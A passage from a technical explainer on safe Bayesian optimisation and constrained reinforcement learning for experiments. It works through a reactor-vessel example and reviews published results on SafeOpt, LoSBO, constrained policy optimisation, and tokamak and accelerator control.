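A single bump as wide as the kernel has a norm equal to its height divided by s, the prior standard deviation. If s is 20 °C, a bump 20 °C high has a norm of 1. With the squared exponential kernel used for the vessel, a bump of the same height but three quarters as wide has a norm of 1.26, and one narrower than about 0.71 times the kernel's width has an infinite norm.

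The vessel's true response, 20 + 20u, is a straight line, and its norm under this kernel is infinite too. Functions with finite norms can come arbitrarily close to that line over the pump's range, but the proof requires the true function itself to have a norm of at most B. An engineer may know roughly how fast a reactor heats up, but that doesn't give them a value for B. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive one from realistic prior knowledge, except in trivial cases.

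Suppose the laboratory enters a value anyway. The temperature model has a prior mean of 60 °C, s = 20 °C and a length scale of 1 mL/min. Runs at 1 and 2 mL/min gave 40 and 60 °C. If R and √λ are both 1 °C and δ is 0.01, the formula gives β = B + 4.6. The table shows how far the agent may go if it certifies settings from the Gaussian process alone, as SafeOpt-MC does.

| Choice of multiplier (illustrative) | β | Certified up to |
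|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2.44 mL/min |
| Formula with B = 1 | 5.6 | 2.19 mL/min |
| Formula with B = 10 | 14.6 | 2.06 mL/min |

The true limit is 3 mL/min, so the formula makes the agent very slow. Researchers therefore usually replace the formula with a constant, which gives up the proof's guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues list published work that used 2, 3 or 4, and Stenger and colleagues report that a constant is still the norm in practical applications.

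### What a constant multiplier costs

Fiedler and colleagues tested how often the usual constant, β = 2, fails by generating 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drawing 10,000 noisy data sets from each. The intervals missed part of the function for 27% of the data sets on average.

A missed interval doesn't always lead to a breach, so they also ran the whole algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. They compared SafeOpt using the constant β with two alternatives: Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for SafeOpt with a β that the theory supports, and LoSBO, which doesn't need the norm. They measured final performance as the recommended setting's distance above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the greatest possible distance.

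| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with a breach, average | Runs with a breach, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
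| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Breaches occurred in about 4% of runs on average, but in more than a quarter of runs on the worst function. A laboratory has one reactor and can't tell beforehand whether it resembles the average function or the worst. When B was correct, the formula prevented breaches, but nearly a third of the runs never got started. When B was a quarter of the correct value, breaches returned, at 13 times the promised 1% on the worst function. Overestimating B is the more cautious error, but doubling the correct value stopped two thirds of the runs at the start. Without a good idea of the norm, a laboratory can't tell whether its B is too low or too high.

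Newer methods estimate the norm from the measurements. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates an upper bound that can differ between regions, so that one region where the function varies sharply doesn't force caution everywhere. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds statistical guarantees for the estimate and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. The paper reports better performance and safety than existing methods in physics simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

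This is progress, but it still requires an assumption. Measurements at a few settings put a lower limit on the norm, since the function must pass near them. An upper limit also depends on what happens between and beyond those settings, where the function might have a sharp peak. A reactor campaign starts under gentle conditions, so its early measurements are the least informative about that peak.

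### Using a slope limit instead

LoSBO, which stands for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, certifies settings without using the Gaussian process. It needs the Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the size of the measurement error. After a trial at x gives the result y, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

The proof is that the true value at x is at least y − E and can fall by at most L × d(x, x′) between x and x′. If both bounds are correct, the trials are certain to be safe. The vessel's earlier climb to 2.89 mL/min followed this rule, with E = 2 °C, L = 25 and the signs reversed.

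The Gaussian process still chooses which of the certified settings to run, so a poor model can waste trials but can't cause a breach. β becomes an ordinary tuning parameter. But unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it will explore everything reachable. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could get stuck in unusual cases, but never saw this happen. They also propose a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, that searches a continuous range directly, and they tested it on functions with up to ten inputs.

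LoSBO's lack of safety violations in the table follows from the proof, because the researchers knew the noise bound and set L 10% above the value they calculated from the true functions. The experiments are good evidence that the algorithm is efficient when it has the right constants, but they don't show what happens when L is wrong.

Suppose someone sets L to 10 °C per mL/min for the vessel. This is an easy mistake, because 10 is the correct slope for the half-size vessel, which cools twice as fast. The run at 2 mL/min peaks at 60 °C, so its upper bound is 62 °C, which leaves a margin of 18 °C below the 80 °C limit. Dividing 18 by 10 gives 1.8, so the agent certifies feed rates up to 3.8 mL/min as safe. At 3.8 mL/min, the contents would pass 80 °C after about 16 minutes and eventually settle at 96 °C.

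The agent could have caught this mistake in time from the data. Runs at 1 and 2 mL/min give 40 and 60 °C, so even if each reading is off by 2 °C, the slope between them is at least 16 °C per mL/min. The agent should calculate this minimum slope for every pair of runs before it certifies anything, and stop if any of them exceeds L. A laboratory can also cap the distance between consecutive trials, so that a wrong constant has less effect.

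These comparisons can show that L is too low, but never that it is high enough, because the response may be steeper where nobody has measured it. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L during the campaign because the trials used for the estimate would already have to be safe. Stenger and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation instead, but an estimate from a simulation is only as accurate as the simulation. Even so, L is much better to rely on than B, because a chemist can reason about whether one more millilitre per minute could add 25 °C and test the answer in a calorimeter.

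### Kernel parameters fitted to a few runs

Most software sets the kernel's length scale and standard deviation by maximum likelihood, using the values that make the existing measurements most probable. This works well in ordinary Bayesian optimisation. In safe optimisation, the first measurements come from a small, well-behaved region, so the fitted values may imply that the response is smooth everywhere, which makes the intervals outside that region too narrow. In the earlier example, raising the length scale from 1 to 2 mL/min was enough to certify feed rates beyond the vessel's true limit.

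Fiedler and colleagues tested the algorithm with a length scale four times too long. They report safety breaches in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. An average can't exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Either is still roughly ten times the guaranteed limit of 1%. The problem also occurs on hardware. Stenger and colleagues cite a 2019 study of autonomous racing in which wrong kernel parameters led to breaches.

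The clearest comparison comes from a linear drive, the motorised axis that moves the wheel of a grinding machine. In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020) tuned two of the drive's controller settings in simulation, with a limit on how far the axis could overshoot its target. Each method started with 15 measurements from a region known to be safe and then ran 50 trials.

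| Method | Median breaches | Final cost (lower is better) | Median computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Bayesian optimisation | 1 | 1.50 × 10⁻⁴ | 303.5 |
| SafeOpt, fitted parameters | 5 | 1.55 × 10⁻⁴ | 710.2 |
| SafeOpt, fixed cautious parameters | 0 | 1.59 × 10⁻⁴ | 707.3 |

With fitted parameters, SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid breaches, had five times as many as constrained optimisation, which allows them. The best settings were far from the limit, so constrained optimisation had little need to run trials near it, while SafeOpt ran trials at the edge of its safe set to enlarge it. Shorter length scales and a larger standard deviation removed the breaches but slowed convergence. The experiment used a version of SafeOpt that searches with a particle swarm and, according to Fiedler and colleagues, has only heuristic safety guarantees. The result therefore shows what practical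 software can do, but it is not a fair test of the original theorem.

For the real machine, Khosravi and colleagues chose constrained optimisation. They first raised each setting from its normal value until the axis began to vibrate. They then limited the search to 75% of these critical values and added a penalty that grew as a setting approached its critical value. Without the penalty, the best settings lay at the edge of the permitted range, where extra forces during grinding could have made the axis unstable.

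The campaign took 46 experiments, including 26 to find the critical values, and halved the initial overshoot. The machine's 20% improvement came from this combination, although Dharmaputra and colleagues credit it to SafeOpt. The approach suits a motor because someone can detect the first vibrations and back off. Doing the same with the vessel would mean raising the feed rate until a runaway began, so a chemist should find the critical conditions in a calorimeter instead.

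A laboratory that has to fit kernel parameters can record the model's prediction before each trial and compare it with the result. If the model predicts 70 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C and the run peaks at 78 °C, the error is four standard deviations, and the agent should widen its intervals before continuing. Fixing cautious parameters in advance avoids relying on this check, and Stenger and colleagues find that many safe-optimisation studies do so. But they point out that it isn't always clear how to choose the parameters for an unknown function.

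### Errors larger than assumed

Every version of the method needs a limit, E, on measurement error. Larger random errors are fairly easy to notice because results from repeated runs at one setting will scatter more than expected. Fiedler and colleagues point out that E can vary with the setting and over time, so a laboratory can enter a larger value where the instrument is less reliable.

A constant error is much harder to detect. Suppose the vessel's thermometer always reads 5 °C too low, but the laboratory allows for an error of only 2 °C. With L = 25, the thermometer reads 55 °C at 2 mL/min, so the agent certifies 2.92 mL/min as safe. At that rate it reads about 73 °C, and the agent certifies 3.10 mL/min. At 3.10 mL/min the contents reach 82 °C, but the thermometer reads 77 °C and the agent records another safe trial. Repeating the trials would give the same readings, so only a second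 thermometer or a check against a known temperature would reveal the fault.

Correctly bounded noise can cause the opposite problem, a false alarm. If the contents are at 79 °C and the reading is 2 °C too high, the display shows 81 °C and someone may trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling E if false alarms would be a serious problem. This would end the vessel's expansion near 2.8 mL/min instead of 2.9.

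### Drift and fouling

Certification also assumes that a safe setting stays safe over time. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) points out that SafeOpt, GoSafe and GoOSE all rely on this assumption. The original SafeOpt is especially vulnerable when this assumption fails, because its bounds can never loosen and its safe set never shrinks.

Once the agent reaches the edge of the safe range, even a small drift can overheat the vessel. If deposits reduce the cooling by 1% per run, running at 2.89 mL/min takes the contents past 80 °C after four runs. By then, the temperature in the reference run at 1 mL/min would have risen from 40 to 40.8 °C, a change well within the 2 °C allowed for measurement error. A reference run nearer the limit would show the drift more clearly but leave less margin if the drift was already large.

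One remedy is to give old measurements less weight by multiplying the kernel by a factor that shrinks with the time between trials, say 0.99 for each trial. With the earlier temperature model, β = 2 and one noise-free run at 2 mL/min, the upper bound for that feed rate starts at 60 °C and rises as the measurement ages. It passes 80 °C on the fifteenth trial, so the feed rate is no longer certified safe unless the agent repeats the run before then. The factor is another assumption, and fouling faster than it allows for can still cause a breach.

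*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* uses this kind of model in an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. The algorithm tracks the safe region as it changes, without having to detect when a change happens. On synthetic data, it was safer than SafeOpt and better at finding good settings. It also stayed within the limits in a realistic case study with gas compressors.

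The quadcopter method instead adapts only after there is evidence of a change. Stenger and colleagues group it with methods that discard old data after a reset. The agent doesn't have to guess the rate of drift, but the trial that reveals the change may itself breach a safety limit, and the agent needs a setting that is still safe to restart from. Of the 110 hardware papers Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 16 studied safe exploration and only two studied time-varying optimisation, so there is little practical experience with these remedies.

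A feedback controller may be a better way to handle slow drift. The agent chooses a target temperature, such as 75 °C, and the controller adjusts the pump to hold it. As the jacket fouls, the controller slows the feed without any new certification. The limit on the target is then a known constraint, but the controller can still overshoot, and it doesn't measure how much unreacted reagent has built up.

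### Ignition and boiling

A Lipschitz constant is useful only if the response changes gradually. Suppose the reaction ignites and runs away just above 2.7 mL/min, and the peak temperature jumps from 74 to 150 °C. All the runs up to 2.7 mL/min would lie on a straight line with a slope of 20 °C per mL/min, and nothing in them would indicate the jump.

A larger L wouldn't help. If the jump happens within one 0.01 mL/min step of the pump, L would have to be at least 7,600 °C per mL/min. Where the upper bound on temperature is 62 °C, the agent could then certify a move of only 0.002 mL/min. The pump can't make a step that small, so the campaign would never leave its starting point. Gaussian processes with the usual smooth kernels have the same problem. The feed rate alone may also no longer predict the temperature, because a reaction that has ignited can stay hot after the pump slows down.

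Boiling can also mask a hazard, because it holds the temperature steady while the reaction releases more heat. Tetrahydrofuran boils at 66 °C, so the thermometer may show 66 °C at feed rates of 2.3, 2.5 and 2.7 mL/min. The extra heat produces vapour, and if the condenser can't keep up, the pressure rises or the solvent boils away. A model fitted to the temperature readings will predict with increasing certainty that faster feeding is harmless. The agent should therefore stop when the temperature suddenly plateaus, and pressure needs its own limit and sensor. Calorimetry and chemical review before the campaign have to identify the conditions where ignition can occur, so that the agent's search excludes them.

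### Peaks that the final reading misses

The algorithm can use only the measurements that people choose to record. Suppose an agent tries a feed schedule of 5 mL/min for 15 minutes followed by 2 mL/min for 30. The vessel reaches 98 °C when the pump slows down, then cools to 62 °C by the end. If the software stores only the final temperature, it will record a margin of 18 °C below the 80 °C limit and use that result to certify faster schedules.

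Applying the 80 °C limit to the highest temperature in the run, as before, avoids this. Khosravi and colleagues did the same for the linear drive, where the constraint applies to the largest position error between arriving at the working position and leaving it. The period has to cover every moment when harm could occur, including the heating and cooling stages of a chemical run.

Even the recorded maximum can be too low. At a feed rate of 5 mL/min, the vessel is warming by 4 °C a minute when it passes 80 °C. A thermometer that lags by half a minute then reads 2 °C low, which uses up the whole margin for measurement error. The laboratory should add this error to E or limit how fast the temperature may rise.

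### A comparison on a chemical process

Most of the evidence so far comes from machines and invented functions. *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (Lee and del Rio Chanona, 2025) compares SafeOpt, GoOSE, a trust-region method and StableOpt on the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard benchmark in chemical engineering. The trust-region method keeps the search close to settings where the model has predicted well. StableOpt looks for settings that still perform well after a worst-case disturbance, which would matter if a pump delivered more than its setting.

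The study compared the methods on speed, handling of unknown constraints, practicality and robustness to disturbances, and found that each had different strengths and limitations. SafeOpt and GoOSE were awkward for a continuous process because they need a list of separate settings. Along with StableOpt, they also could not handle several safety constraints at once, although an existing extension, SafeOpt-MC, adds this to SafeOpt. These findings are useful because chemical processes usually have both continuous settings and several safety constraints. However, the benchmark reactor has no jacket fouling or unexpected reactions, so the comparison is more useful for choosing a method than for estimating how often each would breach a limit in a plant.

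### When caution is enough

Constant multipliers have a good practical record. The drone in the earlier tests stayed above its threshold for 30 evaluations with a constant of 2. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, using the same constant led to better settings than using the correct formula, and caused no breach in 96% of runs. A formula that stops a third of campaigns before they begin may lead people to go back to tuning by hand, which has no safety guarantee either.

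Fiedler and colleagues accept part of this argument. They conclude that, in practice, SafeOpt produces "cautious" behaviour and doesn't enforce hard safety limits. Stenger and colleagues also call such caution useful. But nobody can tune the multiplier safely on the equipment itself, because a laboratory that tries several values and keeps one that caused no breaches has already taken the risk the algorithm was meant to prevent.

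*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) presents a method that limits the number of unsafe trials. It adjusts its intervals as results arrive, widening them after errors and narrowing them while the predictions hold. The method therefore depends less on a correct kernel or norm, but it learns partly from its failures, so it suits only experiments where a few failures are acceptable.

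The same test applies to a constant β. If an independent interlock reliably stops the reaction before the vessel can overheat, an interval that is too narrow wastes one run, and caution is probably enough. Without that protection, the same error can injure someone. Setting δ = 0.01 in the software is no evidence that the error will happen in only one campaign in a hundred.

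## Reinforcement learning under constraints

Safe Bayesian optimisation chooses the settings before a run and learns from the result afterwards. Some experiments also need decisions during the run. A fusion plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, an electron beam shifts as its magnets warm up, and a chemist would want to slow the vessel's pump if the temperature climbed too fast. In these experiments, the agent has to learn a policy for choosing actions as conditions change, and the safety limit has to apply to everything the policy might do throughout the run.

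### Adding a cost to the reward

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. If π is the policy, r_t the reward at step t and c_t the cost, the agent looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

E is the average over everything that varies between runs, d is the limit, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later steps count for less. For the vessel, the reward could be the grams of product formed in each ten-second step. The cost could be 1 on the step when the contents first pass 80 °C and 0 on every other step. Without a discount, J_C is then the probability that the contents pass 80 °C during a run.

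Discounting can weaken a safety limit without anyone noticing. With γ = 0.99, a breach at the end of an hour-long run of 360 steps counts less than 3% as much as one at the start, even though the vessel tends to be hottest late in the run. A laboratory should leave the safety cost undiscounted or set γ much closer to 1 for it.

### What an average allows

If the limit is 0.01 expected breaches per episode, an agent whose policy stays exactly at that limit for 500 episodes meets the constraint throughout. The expected total is still five breaches, and at least one is almost certain if the episodes are independent.

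The constraint also lets the agent choose where the breaches occur. Suppose a gentle feeding schedule never overheats the vessel, while a fast one makes 5 g more product but overheats the vessel in one run out of five. With a limit of 0.01, the best policy is to pick the fast schedule at random in one run out of 20, since 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. An agent that does this is working correctly, because this policy is the best solution to the problem people gave it.

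Even when the cost is measured in degrees above the limit, a policy that overshoots by 100 °C in one run out of 100 has the same expected cost as one that overshoots by 1 °C in every run.

Limits on an average suit harm that adds up gradually better, such as wear on a pump or solvent vapour released over a month. GoSafeOpt can't handle these cumulative limits, but a constrained Markov decision process expresses them directly.

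### Raising the price of a breach

Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a price, ν, that the agent pays for each unit of cost. The agent maximises J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d), and after each batch of runs the algorithm adjusts the price:

ν_new = max(0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d))

The penalty weight goes up if the cost was above the limit and comes down if it was below. The learning rate α sets the size of the change.

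Suppose the agent chooses between the two feeding schedules in batches of 100 runs, with α = 100 and a penalty per breach, ν, that starts at zero. The fast schedule is worth choosing while its extra 5 g exceeds its expected breach penalty of 0.2ν.

| Batch (illustrative) | Price of a breach at the start | Schedule | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 g | Fast | 20 |
| 2 | 19 g | Fast | 20 |
| 3 to 16 | 38 g, falling by 1 g per batch | Gentle | 0 |
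| 17 | 24 g | Fast | 20 |

The penalty for breaches rises only after they occur, so the vessel overheats 40 times before the agent changes its behaviour. The penalty then falls while no more occur, until the fast schedule is worthwhile again. In the long run the agent uses the fast schedule in about one batch out of 20, which brings the average breach rate to the permitted 0.01.

A neural network's policy changes more gradually than this, but the same swings occur. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested a Lagrangian method on simulated robots and found that it often over- or under-corrected. They point out that only the policy at the end of training is sure to satisfy the constraint. That may be enough in a simulator. On the vessel, each intermediate policy controls a batch of real runs, so safety during learning has to be a separate requirement.

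With a high starting penalty of 1,000, the simplest robots respected the limit but could earn much less reward. Achiam and colleagues also argue that a high penalty may fall before the agent learns the behaviour that makes it necessary. Their simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. It then exceeded the limit because the penalty could not rise fast enough. An agent running a chemical reaction could exceed its limit in the same way if it learned late in a campaign that a burst of fast feeding raises the yield.

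A fixed penalty is even harder to set correctly. In the four-legged robot's task, a penalty of 1 led to policies with very large safety violations, while a penalty of 5 led to policies that never earned any reward.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues proposed an algorithm that tries to keep every policy within the limit during training. It collects a batch of runs with the current policy, π_k, and estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward or cost it leads to than the policy's usual choice in that state. The next policy is the one with the largest estimated gain in reward that meets two conditions:

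J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d, and D_KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

A_C is the cost advantage of taking action a in state s. D_KL measures how much the new policy's choices differ from the old one's, averaged over the states in the batch. Here δ is a step size, not a probability of failure. The small step matters because the cost estimate comes from states the old policy visited, and a very different policy would visit others.

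The algorithm then checks the proposed step against the batch and shortens it if the estimated cost is too high. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no small step can satisfy the constraint, the algorithm takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

The proof gives a worst case for each update:

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 (illustrative values), the last term is 140. If the vessel incurred a cost of 1 for every step above 80 °C, its total discounted cost could never exceed 100, so the bound would permit it to stay above the limit for the whole run. The theorem explains why small steps help, but it gives a laboratory no useful safety margin.

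In experiments, the algorithm did much better than its worst case. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point mass, the four-legged robot and a humanoid to run in a circle while staying inside a safe zone narrower than the circle. The point mass and the four-legged robot also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The method kept the cost close to the limit for nearly all of training and earned no less reward than the Lagrangian method. Because the cost stays close to the limit, a laboratory that sets d = 0.01 should expect nearly as many breaches as that limit allows.

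Rare breaches also make the cost hard to estimate. In a batch of 20 runs, a policy exactly at the 0.01 limit would have no breaches 82% of the time, and a single breach would make its estimated rate five times the limit. Achiam and colleagues reduce this problem by training a model to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state soon and adding that estimate to the cost. For the vessel, a simpler option would be a cost that starts to rise at 70 °C, so that the agent could learn from near-breaches in runs that never reach 80 °C.

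### Keeping a way back

An agent can be within its limits and still have no safe way to stop. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) give the example of a beginner flying a model helicopter, who stays low enough to land it safely by cutting the power. They note that most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy can always get from any state to any other. This assumption fails when a helicopter crashes or a glass vessel cracks, because no policy can return the system to its earlier state.

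They therefore define safety by the ability to return. The agent explores until someone recalls it, which may happen at any time, and then switches to a return policy. Exploration is safe if, for a chosen probability q,

P(the agent gets back to its starting state) ≥ q

This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the system works. Defining safety as a list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because risk depends on how often the agent uses them. If q is 95%, an outlet with a 1% chance of clogging per use is acceptable to use once, but the chance that it clogs at least once in 100 uses is 63%.

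The agent also needs a single return policy that works in every case it considers possible. Suppose one of two additives would stop a runaway reaction while the other would make it worse, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A return policy exists in either case, but the agent can't tell which one to follow.

An agent that plans with an average model can overestimate its chance of success. Suppose a drain valve either always opens or never does, with equal probability. An average model gives each attempt an independent 50% chance, so it predicts a 99.9% chance of success within ten attempts. The true chance is 50%, however often the agent tries.

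Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding policies that meet their definition is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. They replace the requirement with a stricter one that makes the problem practical to solve. Their algorithm uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step. For the valve, the penalty is 0.5 per attempt, which reduces the estimated chance of return to zero. This is safe but rules out exploration that a 50% requirement would have allowed. Once the algorithm has found the best return policy, choosing where to explore becomes a Markov decision process with a constraint on the estimated chance of return.

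A later simulation shows why the agent needs both to avoid unsafe steps and to keep a way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a simulated rover on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Martian terrain. A version that avoided unsafe steps but didn't check for a way back soon got stuck. Another version checked only that it could return, but the model wrongly treated every place as reachable. The full algorithm explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater.

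Unlike a rover stopped on flat ground, the vessel keeps changing state after the pump stops, because its contents are still reacting. If the cooling fails, stopping the pump is therefore a reliable return policy only while the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR) is at most 80 °C.

### Planning with an uncertain model

Model-based methods learn how the apparatus responds and use this to plan. In Gaussian-process predictive control, a Gaussian process might predict how much a vessel's temperature will change over the next ten seconds, given the vessel's current state and the pump speed. Before each action, the agent simulates many sequences of pump speeds for the next ten minutes. It rejects any sequence in which the predicted temperature plus a margin for uncertainty passes 80 °C. It then applies only the first pump speed from the best remaining sequence, reads the thermometer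 and plans again.

The margin depends on how prediction errors accumulate. Suppose the prediction error for each ten-second step has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation after 60 steps is about 1 °C, because some cancel out and the cooling damps the older ones. But if the model has the heat of reaction wrong, all the errors have the same sign, and their combined standard deviation is about 7.6 °C. A planner that assumes independent errors would then leave far too small a margin.

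A Lyapunov function can show that a backup controller works without simulating every possible future. It assigns each state a number that falls whenever the backup is in control, much as a ball's height falls when it rolls into a bowl. For the vessel, take a backup that feeds 2 mL/min, which brings the contents to 60 °C, and let

V = (T − 60)²

The temperature moves towards 60 °C from either side, so V always falls. A vessel that starts between 40 and 80 °C, where V is at most 400, therefore stays in that range. The agent can try other pump speeds inside the range, as long as it switches to the backup before the temperature leaves it.

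The same calculation shows how much model error the backup can tolerate. With the backup running at 80 °C, the reaction heats the contents by 4 °C per minute and the jacket cools them by 6 °C per minute. The backup therefore still works if the jacket loses up to a third of its cooling. As measurements narrow down the true cooling rate, the agent can certify a faster backup. For a real reaction, V would also have to account for the unreacted reagent, which the vessel's equation leaves out.

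These models can make learning on real equipment practical because they need far fewer measurements than a neural-network policy. *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* (Kaiser, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Gaussian-process predictive control could train directly on an accelerator, but warns that this method takes longer to choose each action and exposes the agent to real disturbances during training.

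### Training in a simulator first

Teams usually let the agent make its mistakes in simulation rather than on the apparatus. They build a simulator from equations or fit a model to recorded data, train the policy there, and test it under conditions it hasn't seen. They then run the policy on the apparatus within fixed limits and without further learning.

Because no simulator matches the apparatus exactly, teams often vary the simulated properties between training runs, a method called domain randomisation. If the simulator draws the vessel's cooling coefficient from the range 0.08 to 0.12 per minute instead of fixing it at 0.1, the highest constant feed rate that is safe across the whole range is 2.4 mL/min. A policy that reads the thermometer can learn to feed faster than this when the early readings are low, because at 2.4 mL/min a vessel with the best cooling reaches 48 °C after ten minutes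 and one with the worst reaches 53 °C.

If a team combines this method with a limit on average cost, the policy can meet the limit and still be unsafe for some vessels. For example, a policy that is allowed to overheat the vessel in 1% of simulated runs can overheat every vessel in the worst-cooled 1% of the range and never overheat the rest. If a laboratory's real vessel falls in that 1%, it would overheat in every run. The team should therefore check the policy at the worst values in the range as well as on average.

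### Plasma control at TCV and DIII-D

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, in a doughnut-shaped chamber. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network trained to set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second at the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The network learned entirely in simulation, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. The team varied uncertain properties of the plasma between simulated runs, and added sensor noise, delays and voltage errors based on measurements from the real machine.

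The team trained the policy to stay within operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, by ending the simulator run and giving the policy a large negative reward whenever it broke one. They used the same method to keep the policy away from conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate.

On the real tokamak, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the network, which ran without the random variation it had used to explore. In the basic test, the typical error was 0.62 kA in the plasma current and 0.75 cm in the plasma's shape, well within the team's targets of 5 kA and 2 cm. The network also produced several harder shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber for 200 milliseconds. Before one test with extra heating, the team ran the same controller without the heating, which is a sensible way to introduce a policy in stages.

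This is strong evidence that a policy can transfer from a good simulator to fast, complicated equipment, but much weaker evidence about safe exploration, since the policy didn't explore on the machine. Training also only discourages the network from breaking a limit, so the network itself can still issue a command that would break one. A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. New runs on TCV supported the simulated results.

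The DIII-D tokamak in San Diego provides a clearer example of a safety limit that went wrong. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, wanted to keep the plasma pressure high without a tearing instability, which can abruptly end the plasma and damage a large reactor. They trained the agent on a model that predicts the pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead, so it didn't learn on the tokamak. Its reward was

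R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β_N is a measure of pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing and k is a threshold. Crossing the threshold replaces the whole reward for pressure with a negative number, so the agent puts staying below it first.

In a comparison run, a conventional controller held β_N at 2.3. Tearing began after 2.6 seconds, and the plasma collapsed half a second later. The team then ran trained policies with three values of the threshold k. With k = 0.5 and k = 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of its main phase. With the most cautious threshold, k = 0.2, the predicted likelihood of tearing stayed very low for five seconds, but a large instability developed at 5.5 seconds. The model could predict it 300 milliseconds before the collapse, and the agent tried to reduce the heating, but the beam power was already at its permitted minimum, a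 limit that had not been included in the training.

The vessel could fail in the same way if its real pump had to keep a slow flow to stop the nozzle from clogging, but the simulator let the agent turn the pump off. The policy would learn to depend on turning it off, which is impossible on the real vessel. With only one run per threshold, the experiments can't establish which threshold is best. But they show that a more cautious reward isn't necessarily safer, and that the model used for training needs to include every limit on the real controls.

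Other tokamak teams also train their agents off the machine. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) uses the NSFsim simulator. Wang, Pau and colleagues built training environments for rampdown, the stage in which operators shut the plasma down (*Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites further work on the EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U tokamaks, including a 2026 study in a simulator calibrated with EXL-50U experiments.

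### A trained policy against Bayesian optimisation

Kaiser and colleagues made a rare direct comparison between a policy trained in advance and an optimiser that learns on the machine. The task was to adjust five magnets at the ARES accelerator in Hamburg until an electron beam had the right position and size on a screen. They trained the policy for 6 million steps in a simulator with randomised beams and misaligned magnets, then ran it on the accelerator without further training. The optimiser used Bayesian optimisation and started each trial on the accelerator with no earlier data.

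| Measure | Trained policy | Bayesian optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, 300 simulated trials | 4 µm | 45 µm |
| Median error, 22 real trials | 24 µm | 44 µm |
| Real trials that came within 40 µm of the target | 55% | 45% |
| Median steps to get that close on the machine | 12 | 45 |
| Steps allowed on the machine | 50 | 75 |

The policy's advantage shrank considerably on the real machine, partly because the screen could measure only to about 20 µm. The policy had the smaller error in 13 of the 22 real trials, which could easily happen by chance if the methods were equally accurate. Its speed is more impressive, since when it reached the target it usually needed about a quarter as many steps as the other method.

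Transferring a policy from simulation to the accelerator also took a lot of work. Several earlier policies did well in simulation but failed completely on the real machine, whereas most versions of the Bayesian optimiser worked about as well on both. The policy also relied on the machine's calibration. In the vessel example, a policy trained with an accurate pump could overheat the contents if the real pump delivered more than its setting, while an optimiser that learned from real runs would have that error reflected in its data.

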